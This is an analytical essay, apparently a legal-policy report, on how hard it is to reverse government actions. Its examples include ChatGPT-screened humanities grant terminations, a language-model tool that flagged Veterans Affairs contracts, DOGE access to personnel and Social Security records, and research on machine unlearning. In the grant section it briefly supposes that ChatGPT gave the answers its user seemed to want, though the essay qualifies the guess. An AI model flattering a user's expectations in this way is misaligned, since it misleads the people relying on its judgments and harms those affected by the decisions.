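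For each grant that NEH staff had marked "N/A", Fox pasted the short description from the spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He told it to begin with yes or no and to answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT's answers were often strange. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitize old medical books with movable paper flaps, on the grounds that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization". McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied the answers Fox seemed to want. That is a guess, and the prompt's wording, "relate at all", together with descriptions only a few sentences long, would explain many of the answers without it.

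The grants might have been cancelled even if ChatGPT had given better answers, because Fox and Cavanaugh had decided to end nearly all of them. ChatGPT helped them produce a reason for each cancellation quickly. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked Fox to spare projects where the spreadsheet showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McMahon certified a separate group of plaintiffs whose grants the government had ended without marking them as DEI, apparently because the previous administration had awarded them. The final lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era awards were kept.

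McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed his signature and sent them from an outside email account. The letters took effect on or about the day they were sent and said that "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notice impossible. Fox had told McDonald of pressure from above, but Cavanaugh later testified that this was only a tactic to speed things up. McDonald had doubts about particular grants on April 1, so even a few days' pause could have given him time to press those doubts, though he seems to have had no power to insist.

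### Thirteen months without the grants

The lawsuits began in May 2025. On July 25 McMahon suspended the terminations and barred NEH from giving the money to anyone else, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She did not order payment because she thought only the Court of Federal Claims could order it. The Authors Guild, a writers' association and one of the plaintiffs, told members that NEH was refusing to release further money while the case was pending. In her final ruling on May 7, 2026, McMahon still described the terminations as in effect. Her interim order had kept the money available for over nine months without getting it to its intended recipients.

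In her final ruling, McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the equal protection guarantee, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. She ordered the government to rescind the letters and treat them as having no effect, but added that the order did not require immediate payment.

This was partly a way of keeping the case in McMahon's court. The government argued that the case was a contract dispute. McMahon answered that the plaintiffs wanted an unconstitutional decision canceled, and that any payment would be a consequence of canceling it. She added that the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear First Amendment claims or grant this kind of order. A plaintiff also cannot pursue a claim there while another suit over largely the same facts is pending elsewhere. A grantee who needs both a constitutional ruling and an order to pay may therefore have to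 bring two cases, one after the other.

McMahon found the harm irreparable, citing interrupted research, canceled public programs and the effect on free expression. Part of that finding follows from a legal rule, under which even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms counts as irreparable. It does not measure how much research the grantees lost. Their individual situations give a better idea:

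| Grantee | What the termination took | What later payment could restore |
|---|---|---|
| William Goldstein, biographer | The last $10,000 of a $60,000 grant | Nearly all of the money, late |
| Valerie Orlando, professor of French | A stipend for concentrated research in summer 2025 | The stipend, and a different summer |
| Elizabeth Kadetsky, professor of English | A $60,000 grant for which, she says, NEH required a year's leave | The money, but not the leave unless her university agrees to another |
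| Lee Jasperse, teaching fellow | $30,000 that paid for a fellowship at a historical society | The money, and the fellowship only if the society still offers it |

The same correction repairs Goldstein's loss much more fully than Jasperse's. Goldstein's loss is close to an ordinary late payment, which courts regard as repairable. Jasperse says he had given up other major assignments and depended almost entirely on the award for income, so he would have been short of money for living expenses within weeks.

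### Where the humanities money stands

Rescinding a termination letter is quick, but the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) warned that reinstating its terminated grants could take several months because it had many awards to process and few staff. Under its *Reinstatements of Terminated Awards Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published on June 17, each recipient first had to submit a form showing that the project could still go ahead and that qualified people were available to do it. NEH would then review the form, perhaps ask for changes, and issue a new notice before the recipient could draw money.

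Staffing had been part of the dispute. The scholarly associations had also challenged NEH's closing of offices and programs, but McMahon dismissed those claims in 2025. Their appeal was due for argument on May 29, 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' statement *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026). If a government cuts staff while cancelling grants, fewer people are left to reverse the cancellations.

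The National Endowment for the Humanities tried to restore the time that projects lost. A project with four months or less left in April 2025 gets seven months from reinstatement, including three for hiring and restarting. A project with five to twelve months left gets fifteen. Recipients can also claim for eligible work they did while the grant was terminated, including projects they finished, but this helps only those who could afford to continue without the grant.

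The total award stays the same, so a museum that has to recruit a new curator pays for the search out of its original budget. NEH can refuse reinstatement if the project has changed too much or if the organization can't find qualified staff, even if the original staff left because of the termination. Its companion guide, *Restarting Your Project* (2026), tells recipients to consider how their staffing, priorities and budgets may have changed. Reversing a mistaken termination is costly, and grantees bear much of that cost.

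On June 25, a research administrator was still asking in an online discussion, *NEH Reinstatements* (2026), whether anyone's award had been reinstated. The government appealed on July 6. In a July 24 broadcast, Veltman (2026) reported that it was still unclear when NEH would distribute the money.

The Authors Guild plaintiffs' lawyers asked the judge to reserve 15% of the payments in case she later awarded them a fee from the recovered money. On August 5 she reserved 2.5%, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On a $60,000 grant with nothing yet paid, that is $1,500 instead of $9,000. She accepted that once the money had gone out to the whole class, the lawyers would have no way to collect a fee from it, but she kept the reserve small because reserved money could not be spent on the work NEH had approved.

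Like the Supreme Court, she reasoned that money is easier to hold than to collect, in this case from 1,400 people. But she also considered the harm of holding it and limited the amount accordingly, while the Supreme Court's order let the department stop all of the payments.

NEH set November 30, 2026 as the ordinary deadline for reinstatement forms, after which it may close the grants of recipients who have not responded. As of the August order, the terminations were void, the appeal was pending, and grantees could get money only award by award, minus the reserve. If the government wins the appeal, it could try to end the grants again and perhaps demand repayment of money that many scholars will already have spent on rent and research.

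### Veterans Affairs and the "munchable" contracts

Contracts differ from grants in that the government is buying something it needs and usually has a right to stop buying. In early 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer, wrote a program that used a general-purpose language model to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program labeled these contracts "munchable". The news organization ProPublica obtained the code and results and published its findings in June 2025.

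The program sent the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words. Federal contracts can be far longer, and the opening pages may include little about what the contractor does for patients. The model also had to judge whether the department could do the work itself, without information about the department's staff or what they could do.

The model also got contract values wrong. It listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. An error that large would make a minor maintenance agreement look like one of the biggest savings on the list.

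The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had since canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The overlap does not prove that the program caused the cancellations. The department replied that its own employees had reviewed every contract before deciding. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to simply follow his code's output.

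The gap between 2,000 flags and two dozen known cancellations fits the department's account that people rejected many of the suggestions, but it does not show how well they reviewed the ones they accepted. Even a careful reviewer may make a poor decision when shown a false value of $34 million, so it matters whether the reviewers worked from the contracts or from the program's summary.

Up to that point, almost everything was reversible. A false flag can be removed without harm if no one has acted on it. A cancellation is harder to undo, because federal contracts normally let the government withdraw for its own convenience. The government pays for work already done, some closing costs and a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit the contractor expected from the rest. A company that lost its contract because a model misread the price may therefore have no right to get it back.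 If the department later finds that it needs the gene-sequencing machine, it may have to negotiate a new contract, perhaps at a higher price, while the machine goes without maintenance.

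## Records disclosed, deleted or made wrong

A program could delete Carol Dunne's file at the benefits agency, an official could enter a false fact in it, or the agency could show it to people who had no right to see it. Each might take a single command, but the agency's chances of undoing the damage differ greatly.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's personnel records, makes a similar distinction in its staff security training. According to Judge Denise Cote's opinion in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), the training covers losing access to data, wrongly changing or destroying it, and improperly viewing or copying it. Cote wrote that improper viewing or copying can do permanent harm because it may be impossible to get the data back.

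### Deleted records and their backups

An agency can restore a deleted record exactly if it loads a complete backup before the record's absence affects anyone outside the agency. Someone still has to re-enter whatever staff added after the backup was made, as with Dunne's new address.

In January 2021 the British government disclosed that faulty code had deleted about 210,000 offence records, relating to some 113,000 people, from the Police National Computer. The code belonged to a program that routinely removes records the police have no legal right to keep. Loading an old copy would also have brought back records that the program had rightly deleted, so the recovery plan ended with a step for deleting those again. Until the records were restored, an officer who searched for one of the 113,000 people might have missed an earlier offence, and restoring the record later would not change what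 the officer had done.

OPM's systems could cause a similar problem on a larger scale. Cote gives the example of an outage that interrupts pension payments to three million households. A backup would let OPM make the payments, but it would not undo the effects of paying late.

### Living people recorded as dead

In April 2025 the Social Security Administration put more than 6,000 living immigrants in its death records. The government had revoked their temporary permission to stay and wanted to pressure them to leave by cutting them off from jobs, banks and benefits. The White House said they were criminals or suspected terrorists. Officials supplied the names in bulk, with no documented use of AI. They made the false entries deliberately, for their effects, which depended on how widely the agency's death records are shared.

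The agency shares its death records with other parts of the government, and approved banks, insurers and credit bureaus can subscribe to a version of them. Each recipient checks the names against its own records. A bank may then freeze an account, and a credit bureau may mark a person as deceased. The agency can quickly delete a false date of death from its own database and include the correction in a later update, but each recipient still has to apply that update and reverse whatever it did in the meantime.

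Someone the agency has wrongly recorded as dead must generally visit a Social Security office with original identification. The office can then correct the record and provide a letter to show to banks and others. The Washington Post reported that some of the immigrants did this within weeks and had their records restored. The agency had created the list and knew who was on it, so it could have removed the whole list itself instead of requiring people the government was trying to deport to prove their identity at a government office.

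Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency that corrects a record at someone's request must tell the outside recipients listed in its account of past disclosures. But the Act generally protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most of these immigrants probably could not use it.

### The personnel files in early 2025

On the evening of January 20, 2025, OPM's technical staff received an urgent call asking them to give a six-person "political team" access to the agency's systems. By February 7, OPM had given administrator rights in at least one system to twenty people connected with DOGE, including three of OPM's own new leaders. The systems held Social Security numbers, bank details and health information on tens of millions of past, current and prospective federal employees. Officials made these decisions themselves, with no documented use of AI.

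OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, wrote at the time that there were no immediate plans to change anything, but the team might need to move quickly. On February 6 the Washington Post reported the team's access, and OPM's chief information officer, Gregory Hogan, began revoking some of that access the same day. He wrote that the team had never needed two of the main personnel databases.

Federal employees and their unions sued on February 11. On June 9, Judge Cote found that OPM had probably broken the Privacy Act, which lets an agency's staff see personal records without consent if they need them for their duties. She held that a possible future need was not enough. On June 20, she issued a preliminary injunction that restricted DOGE agents' access to the records and required OPM to report who had access. The plaintiffs had also asked her to make the agents destroy any copies, but she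 granted only part of their request.

The government argued that there was no irreparable harm because nobody had shown that the records became public. Cote replied that disclosure inside the government can be irreparable too. She cited a 2019 appeals court decision, later vacated on other grounds, which found that President Trump and his family faced irreparable harm if their financial records went to Congress. This seems right for a medical file, since an employee may mind it being read by a stranger in the next office much more than by a stranger in another country.

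On October 20, 2026, Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its requirement to keep records secure. According to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026), the government argued that the court had nothing more to order because no DOGE agent still had access to the plaintiffs' records and OPM had found no evidence that anyone extracted or improperly shared them. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that Cote disagreed, finding that the government had not shown that the same conduct would not happen again. She left the remedy for later, and no ruling on it seems to have followed by early December.

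### Closed accounts and login records

Ending access is the easiest remedy to carry out and check. *Second Report Pursuant to Preliminary Injunction Order* (Hogan, 2025) lists three DOGE agents who still had access on the day of the injunction and gives the dates in late July when OPM removed it. After that, they could not open the records through those accounts, but the dates don't show whether anyone had copied the records earlier.

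Closing known accounts may not end all access. In the breach that OPM discovered in 2015, its staff noticed one hacker and expelled him from the network, but they did not notice that a second had logged in with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor. There is no evidence that any DOGE agent installed one, but the people involved had administrator rights, and OPM had cut off some of its own database administrators until February 6.

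Login records provide better evidence about the past, and some of it supports the government. OPM's audit up to March 6, 2025, as corrected by Hogan, showed that only four of the twenty people had logged in to the systems at issue. The other sixteen couldn't have copied much directly from those systems by then.

But OPM's records were unreliable. An earlier audit listed six people with access to the government's hiring system who were missing from the March audit, and Hogan could not explain why. The login records also did not cover the employee names and work email addresses that career staff had extracted and given to DOGE agents, who were building a system for emailing the whole federal workforce. Hogan testified that staff might have extracted other data for a project on retirement services. The union's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) counts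 this as a second extraction, although Cote's 2025 opinion treats it only as a possibility.

The government nevertheless told the court in *Reply in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that there was no basis for claiming that DOGE agents had unlawfully taken copies of extracted data. It may have meant that nobody had shown an agent removing sensitive files, and work email addresses are much less sensitive than health records. But the email project shows that people can receive data from a database without the transfer appearing in their login records.

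Hogan's report gives the last date on which each agent logged in to each system, which for two agents was June 26, six days after the injunction. It does not list the files the agents opened or copied. A log of searches and downloads might show those files, if OPM kept one, but it would not show what happened to a file after someone moved it to a personal laptop.

OPM found no evidence of extraction, but the weight of that finding depends on how thoroughly OPM looked. In August 2025 Hogan wrote that OPM planned no further steps to deal with the risks of past access. That December Cote refused the union's request for information about how the agents had used the data, Purifoy reports in *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. The plaintiffs therefore had little means of checking for themselves whether data had been extracted.

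The government also argued that the Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to set aside the decision to grant access, which OPM had already reversed, but not to make OPM investigate further through a forensic audit. If that is right, the court can order little of the difficult part of the correction. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument for a full account of the disclosures, because the Privacy Act requires agencies to keep one for most disclosures outside the agency.

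### Sworn statements about Social Security data

A court can require someone to swear that the copies have been deleted, since it cannot search every laptop. The signer risks prosecution for a false statement and so has good reason to check carefully. But officials can swear only to what they know, which may be little, as a dispute over Social Security records shows.

Unions and retirees sued the Social Security Administration in February 2025 over DOGE's access to its records. A federal court in Maryland blocked the access and ordered DOGE to delete what it had unlawfully obtained, according to Democracy Forward, which represents the plaintiffs. On June 6, 2025, the Supreme Court suspended the preliminary injunction in the case.

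The government had meanwhile assured the courts, according to Democracy Forward (2026), that the DOGE team's access to the records had ended by March 24, 2025, that the agency had given a complete list of the systems involved, and that safeguards kept private servers from connecting to them. On January 16, 2026, the Justice Department filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record". The law professor Steve Vladeck counts six important misstatements that it corrects, five of which came from declarations by Social Security staff.

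A member of the DOGE team emailed a file thought to hold about 1,000 people's records to Steve Davis, a senior adviser at DOGE. The Social Security Administration was unable to open the file to check its contents. Team members also shared data in March 2025 through Cloudflare, a commercial service that the agency had not approved for this. *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (Office of Rep. Larson, 2026) reports that the agency could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still on the server.

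Some uses of the data may also have violated the Maryland court's first order, according to Law360's *SSA To Court* (2026). The agency referred two cases for investigation under the Hatch Act, which limits political activity by federal employees. According to AARP, the organization for older Americans, the agency said it had not yet seen evidence that data had reached a political advocacy group.

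These admissions are strong evidence because they came from the government and hurt its own case, but they do not show that the officials who signed the declarations lied. The agency said it had learned of the Cloudflare sharing only recently, and an honest official can swear to something false if colleagues have moved data without telling anyone.

A sworn statement can also be accurate but too narrow. In February 2025 Hogan swore that none of five DOGE engineers "has access" to EHRI, the government's central personnel database. Cote noted that Hogan did not mention that OPM had given them access and then withdrawn it. Hogan's August report listed two of the five as having had administrator access to a system labeled "EHRI – Databricks" from January 28 until late July. The two statements may concern different routes to the same kind of data, but a judge who had read only the February one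 would have had little reason to suspect a second route.

### Orders to destroy copies

In the OPM case, the American Federation of Government Employees' *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) asks Judge Cote to go beyond certification and order DOGE, its agents and any third party to delete records they took from OPM's systems. Such an order works best against people who admit to having copies. The court can hold them in contempt if they refuse to delete them, and an expert can confirm that a particular drive is empty, but nobody can confirm that no other drive holds a copy.

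This gets harder with time. Trujillo (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer, notes in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that many DOGE agents have left the government since the case began. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported a whistleblower's claim that a former DOGE member had spoken of taking Social Security data to a new job. If the claim is true, the new employer, which is not a party to either case, might also have copies.

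Deleting copies too soon can also destroy evidence. If the Social Security Administration had erased the emailed file because it couldn't open it, nobody could later have used it to find and warn the roughly 1,000 people. A court can avoid this by ordering the holder to lock the copies away, letting an expert examine them, and only then having them destroyed. The plaintiffs' original request to "impound and destroy" the copies allowed for something like this.

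Even complete destruction leaves whatever people learned, as with the diagnosis that a clerk emailed to the wrong person.

### Changing what was exposed

The owner of stolen information can sometimes make the copies useless. This is often better than trying to find every copy, because it works even against people no court can identify.

| Exposed item | Can the owner change it? | What remains afterward |
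|---|---|---|
| Bank account number | Yes, usually within days | Wages and bills to redirect |
| Social Security number | Only in limited cases, such as continuing identity theft | A link between the old and new numbers in government files |
| Home address | Only by moving | The cost of the move |
| Fingerprints | No | A lifelong risk wherever fingerprints prove identity |
| Medical history | No | Whatever readers know or do with it |

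The 2015 breach exposed nearly all these kinds of information. The attackers took background-check data on more than 21 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The direct federal cost of repairs and identity protection was over $500 million. Identity protection can warn people if someone opens a loan in their name, but a former intelligence officer whose fingerprints were stolen can't change them.

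Compensation for a disclosure is also limited. To win damages under the Privacy Act, a person must generally prove a financial loss, which excludes most people whose only injury is that someone read their file. The OPM plaintiffs do not seek damages, which Cote had called a "doubtful and limited" remedy.

### Taxpayers' addresses

Tax records have stronger legal protection. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may give a taxpayer's address to another agency for a criminal investigation, but only under conditions set by Congress. In April 2025 the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a procedure for sharing addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS compared the list with its own files by computer, and in August it sent ICE about 47,000 addresses.

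One of the legal conditions is that the requesting agency must supply an address for the taxpayer, which makes it harder to use tax files to find people. Many of ICE's requests had missing or incomplete addresses, and the IRS's matching process accepted them. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing policy in November 2025, and in February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law approximately 42,695 times. Courts have ruled differently on the agreement itself, and the D.C. Circuit declined to block it that same month.

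The violations were easy to prevent, because a program that can compare 1.28 million names can also reject every request with an empty address field. Once the IRS had sent the addresses to ICE, it could not delete them from ICE's systems. In January 2026 it told Homeland Security about part of the problem and asked for help disposing of the data.

Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts barred immigration officials from using or acting on the tax data. Unlike deletion, a ban on use also covers what officials remember, but it is difficult to enforce. An officer who has seen an address in the tax data can look for the same address in a utility company's records and cite those instead. Deleting the address does not help someone officers have already arrested using the data.

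Compensation is easier to get under tax law than under the Privacy Act. Tax law allows at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, even without proof of financial loss, unless the government made a good-faith mistake about what the law meant. For 42,695 disclosures, the minimum would be almost $43 million. But people would have to sue for it, and someone hiding from ICE is unlikely to do that.

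### When a model has learned from the records

An agency might also train a model on records before a court rules that the agency should never have had them. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the records. Deleting the records afterward leaves the weights unchanged.

How much this matters depends on the model. A formula with thirty weights, fitted to a million benefit files to predict fraud, retains almost nothing about Dunne, but a large language model can memorize and repeat passages from its training data, perhaps including her medical history.

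The most reliable way to remove Dunne's file is to retrain the model without it. This may take minutes for a small fraud model, but it can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the data in advance. If an agency trains twenty models, each on a twentieth of the files, and combines their answers, then removing her file means retraining only one of them, about 5% of the work. If the agency has to remove 20,000 files scattered across all twenty parts, it must retrain every model and saves no work.

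Researchers have also developed methods that need less computation and adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted information. In tests, much of the information remained in the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used such methods to try to remove sets of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which could not be worked out from the ones used in the retraining.

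Zhang and colleagues found an even simpler way to bring information back in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). They rounded the models' weights, which people routinely do to save memory and run models on cheaper hardware. The models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten material before rounding and 83% after. An agency could therefore test a model, find the records gone, and then bring them back by rounding the weights to run it on a smaller computer.

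A more promising method is to suppress the information in one model and then train a new model to imitate it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that the new model was much slower to relearn what they had removed. In their small-scale tests, the best results came close to those of full retraining and required less computing.

Even full retraining can leave deleted text exposed if someone kept the old model. Wu and colleagues, in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025), compared a model's answers before and after exact removal and used the differences to extract the removed text. This sometimes doubled their success rate, and it also worked on simulated medical records. All of these experiments used research models, so they don't show how much an actual government model would reveal, but they suggest that a court should ask what happened to earlier versions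 as well as to the current one.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2023 it required Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete images from its facial recognition system and any models built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The Commission regulates businesses and cannot give such orders to a federal agency, so plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that it has the power to do so.

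Destroying a model ends its use but leaves its past results in place. If a fraud model flagged Dunne last month, her name may now be on a list in the county's computers, and county staff would have to remove it separately.

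## Whether actions that are harder to undo should wait longer

An agency can make good most of a late allowance payment but almost none of a disclosed medical file. That looks like a reason to make the disclosure wait longer before it takes effect, but the conclusion follows only if five premises hold:

1. Some errors come to light only after the decision.
2. For some actions, later correction recovers little of the loss.
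3. Waiting raises the chance of stopping an error before it takes effect.
4. The loss that the wait avoids is greater than the cost of waiting.
5. Officials can tell beforehand which actions are hard to undo.

All five are open to objection. Economists and judges separately worked out similar arithmetic for comparing the loss with the harm from waiting.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it would be worth if left alone. Development is permanent, while waiting keeps both choices available. If people will know more later, waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits misses. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD calls this extra value *quasi-option value* and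 defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth nothing or $180 million, an average of $90 million. A government that must decide today should build. But suppose it can wait a year, at a cost of $10 million, for a study that will settle the valley's value. Half the time the valley will turn out to be worth $180 million, and the government will keep it. Otherwise it will build the dam and get $100 million. The average is $140 million, or $130 million after the cost of the delay, so the government should wait.

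The result depends on all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. If the government could remove the dam for free and get the valley back, it could build immediately and change its mind later. If no study were coming, waiting would only cost $10 million. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that the option value can never exceed the value of the information, so waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything from it.

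Li applies this to software and argues that AI systems built to maximize expected results will commit too early to irreversible actions, because they treat each decision as a one-time calculation. That criticism is fair for a program that ignores the value of waiting, but it applies less clearly to calculation in general, since a program or an agency can include that value.

### How judges weigh two possible mistakes

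A judge who is asked for a preliminary injunction also has to choose before the evidence is complete. Granting it may turn out to be a mistake, and so may refusing it. Judge Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that the judge should choose whichever course is likely to make the cost of being mistaken smaller. His formula is to grant the injunction only if

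P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning should therefore get the injunction only if she stands to lose more than one and a half times as much as the defendant.

In Posner's case, a maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, leaving it with between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers. Damages can usually repair a loss of sales, but not here, because the maker was insolvent and could not be relied on to pay. The maker's own possible loss was mostly repairable because the distributor had posted a $5 million bond. Whether a money loss is irreparable can therefore depend on who would have to pay for it. The US government can always pay, which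 is one reason courts usually treat its late payments as repairable.

The analysis comes from a 1978 article by the law professor John Leubsdorf. Leubsdorf (2007) defended it in *Preliminary Injunctions* against a proposal to grant an injunction to any plaintiff who has some claim and posts a bond covering the defendant's damages. Making plaintiffs pay for the delays they cause is sensible between two companies, but someone whose only income is a suspended benefit can't post a bond.

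Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argues that Posner's formula counts the irreparable harm from a mistaken ruling but omits the irreparable gain. A wrongly refused injunction harms the plaintiff, and it may also give the defendant a gain that no one can take back. He would add those gains to both sides of the formula. His example is a patent dispute, but the argument also applies to government. If an agency unlawfully obtains addresses and uses them to find people before a court intervenes, deleting the addresses does not take away what the agency gained. An agency that expects to keep such gains has an incentive to act before anyone can object, and a waiting period reduces that incentive.

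Other critics doubt that the formula should be used with numbers. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) quotes the remedies scholar Douglas Laycock's objection that each variable stands for a range of possible developments, with probabilities that change at every point, and so has no single value even in theory. Laycock would have judges think in terms such as "strong case" and "severe harm". His objection is persuasive for a single lawsuit, but an agency that takes 10,000 similar actions can check a sample to estimate how many were wrong.

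### A formula for waiting

An agency can use the same reasoning to decide whether a whole class of actions should wait. Waiting pays when

q × p × [(1 − r) × L + C] > K

Here *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, and *q* is the chance that the wait catches a wrong one. *L* is the loss a wrong action causes, *r* is the share of that loss later recovered, and *C* is the cost of the repair, including the time of the person affected. *K* is the average cost of holding one action.

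The expression in square brackets is the loss that remains after everyone has done what they can to correct an error. Waiting avoids that loss each time an error is caught. But the agency can't tell in advance which actions are wrong, so it has to hold all of them and incur *K* each time.

In this invented example, an agency takes 10,000 actions, 2% of which are wrong, and a short wait would catch half of the wrong ones. Each wrong action does $10,000 of harm, and holding each action costs $20.

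| | Mostly recoverable | Mostly permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss later recovered (*r*) | 95% | 10% |
| Repair cost (*C*) | $300 | $2,000 |
| Cost of one error after correction | $500 + $300 = $800 | $9,000 + $2,000 = $11,000 |
| Errors the wait catches | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit of waiting | $80,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Cost of waiting | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Should the actions wait? | No | Yes |

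Even catching every error in the mostly recoverable actions would save only $160,000, so those actions should not wait. The mostly permanent ones should wait even if the agency caught only one error in ten. With a repair cost of $300, the decision changes when *r* is about 83%. If each repair cost $2,000, waiting would break even when the agency eventually recovered the whole loss.

Posner's formula is close to this one. An injunction normally lasts until the trial, when the court finds out who was right, so it is like a wait in which *q* is nearly 100%. The main difference is that courts ignore harm that damages will later cover, while an agency should count the repair cost because somebody has to pay it.

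The formula also helps decide how long to wait. Suppose the $20 pays for five days at $4 a day. For the mostly permanent actions, *p* times the bracket is $220, so each additional percentage point of *q* is worth $2.20 per action. If five more days would raise *q* from 50% to 60%, they would be worth $22 and cost $20. If another five would raise it only to 63%, they would be worth $6.60 and still cost $20, so the agency should wait ten days.

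An action that is harder to undo justifies a longer wait because it makes small gains in *q* worth the delay. But if every error that anyone will find turns up in the first three days, even the most permanent action should not wait a fourth day.

### Would better decisions make the wait unnecessary?

An agency can prevent some errors without a waiting period by checking its facts before it decides, as the British tax authority could have done with the payroll check it skipped. But often only the person affected knows the missing fact, such as that her flight was canceled, and she has no reason to mention it until she hears what the agency is about to do. Asking her before the decision takes just as long as asking her afterward.

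Legal errors are harder to catch in a short wait. A federal court took a year to rule that the humanities grant terminations were unconstitutional, and no reasonable waiting period would last that long. But a few weeks can still give people time to ask for an interim order while there is something left to protect. Brooks (2023) argues that judges deciding such requests should consider option value as well as the merits, because preliminary hearings are distinctive in that the court will get to reconsider. Bray similarly thinks the main purpose of these injunctions is to keep the court's final remedies available. For example, an order forbidding the disclosure of a secret is useless if the secret is already out.

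### A wait in which nobody looks

If an agency holds 10,000 files for 30 days and no one reads them, *q* is close to zero. The agency spends the $200,000, and the same 200 people suffer the same harm a month later. Waiting may even be worse than not waiting if officials take the delay as evidence that someone has checked the files.

For *q* to rise, someone must receive information during the wait and be able to stop the action. A letter that arrives on day 28 of 30 adds little, and so does a reviewer who sees only the software's summary, or one who has doubts but no power to insist, like the acting chairman of the humanities endowment.

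The Child Benefit suspensions allow a rough estimate of *q*. A simplified payroll check later restored 5,327 payments without any reply from the families, a little under two-fifths of the wrongful suspensions. The error rate was 59%. Holding each suspension for a month would have cost about £44 on average, assuming a month's benefit for one child on each claim that really was bad. On those figures, the wait would have been worthwhile if a wrongful suspension cost the family and the tax authority more than about £200 in total, even after the family received its arrears. If replies from families had raised *q* to 80%, the threshold would have been about £94. Nobody measured this cost, but either amount seems plausible for a family that missed several payments. Benefit suspensions are usually quite recoverable, but a wait was probably still worthwhile here because so many of the decisions were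 wrong.

Agencies can also learn without waiting. Bray points out that courts often learn what a new rule does by letting it take effect, so he favors injunctions that protect only the plaintiffs while the rule applies to everyone else. An agency could similarly release 200 of its 10,000 actions and watch what happens. At a 2% error rate, about four would be wrong, and those four would cost $3,200 in total if the actions were mostly recoverable or $44,000 if they were mostly permanent.

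Testing an action to learn about it therefore does much less lasting harm when the agency can undo the action. Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions change when a decision-maker can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing, and a small first batch is a choice of that kind. But the test still harms four people who have not agreed to it.

### How much later correction recovers

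Lichtman doubts that many losses are beyond repair. He suggests that a civil rights activist barred from demonstrating one Sunday might gladly accept enough money to hold ten demonstrations the following week. He thinks most "irreparable" harms are only hard for a court to value. Posner adds that when damages are hard to measure, an award is as likely to be too high as too low. If they are right, *r* is higher than people tend to assume, and fewer actions need to wait.

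This objection would be stronger if governments regularly paid such sums. The activist's bargain works only if someone offers him the money, and people whose files were exposed seldom get such an offer under the Privacy Act. An agency estimating *r* should use the remedies people actually receive.

The agency should also count the people whose errors are never corrected. In the mostly recoverable example, an uncorrected error costs the full $10,000 instead of $800. If more than about 13% of the people wrongly affected never get a correction, the wait saves more than it costs. This assumes the wait would catch their errors as often as other people's. People who never appeal may also ignore a warning letter, so the agency would have to find many of those errors itself.

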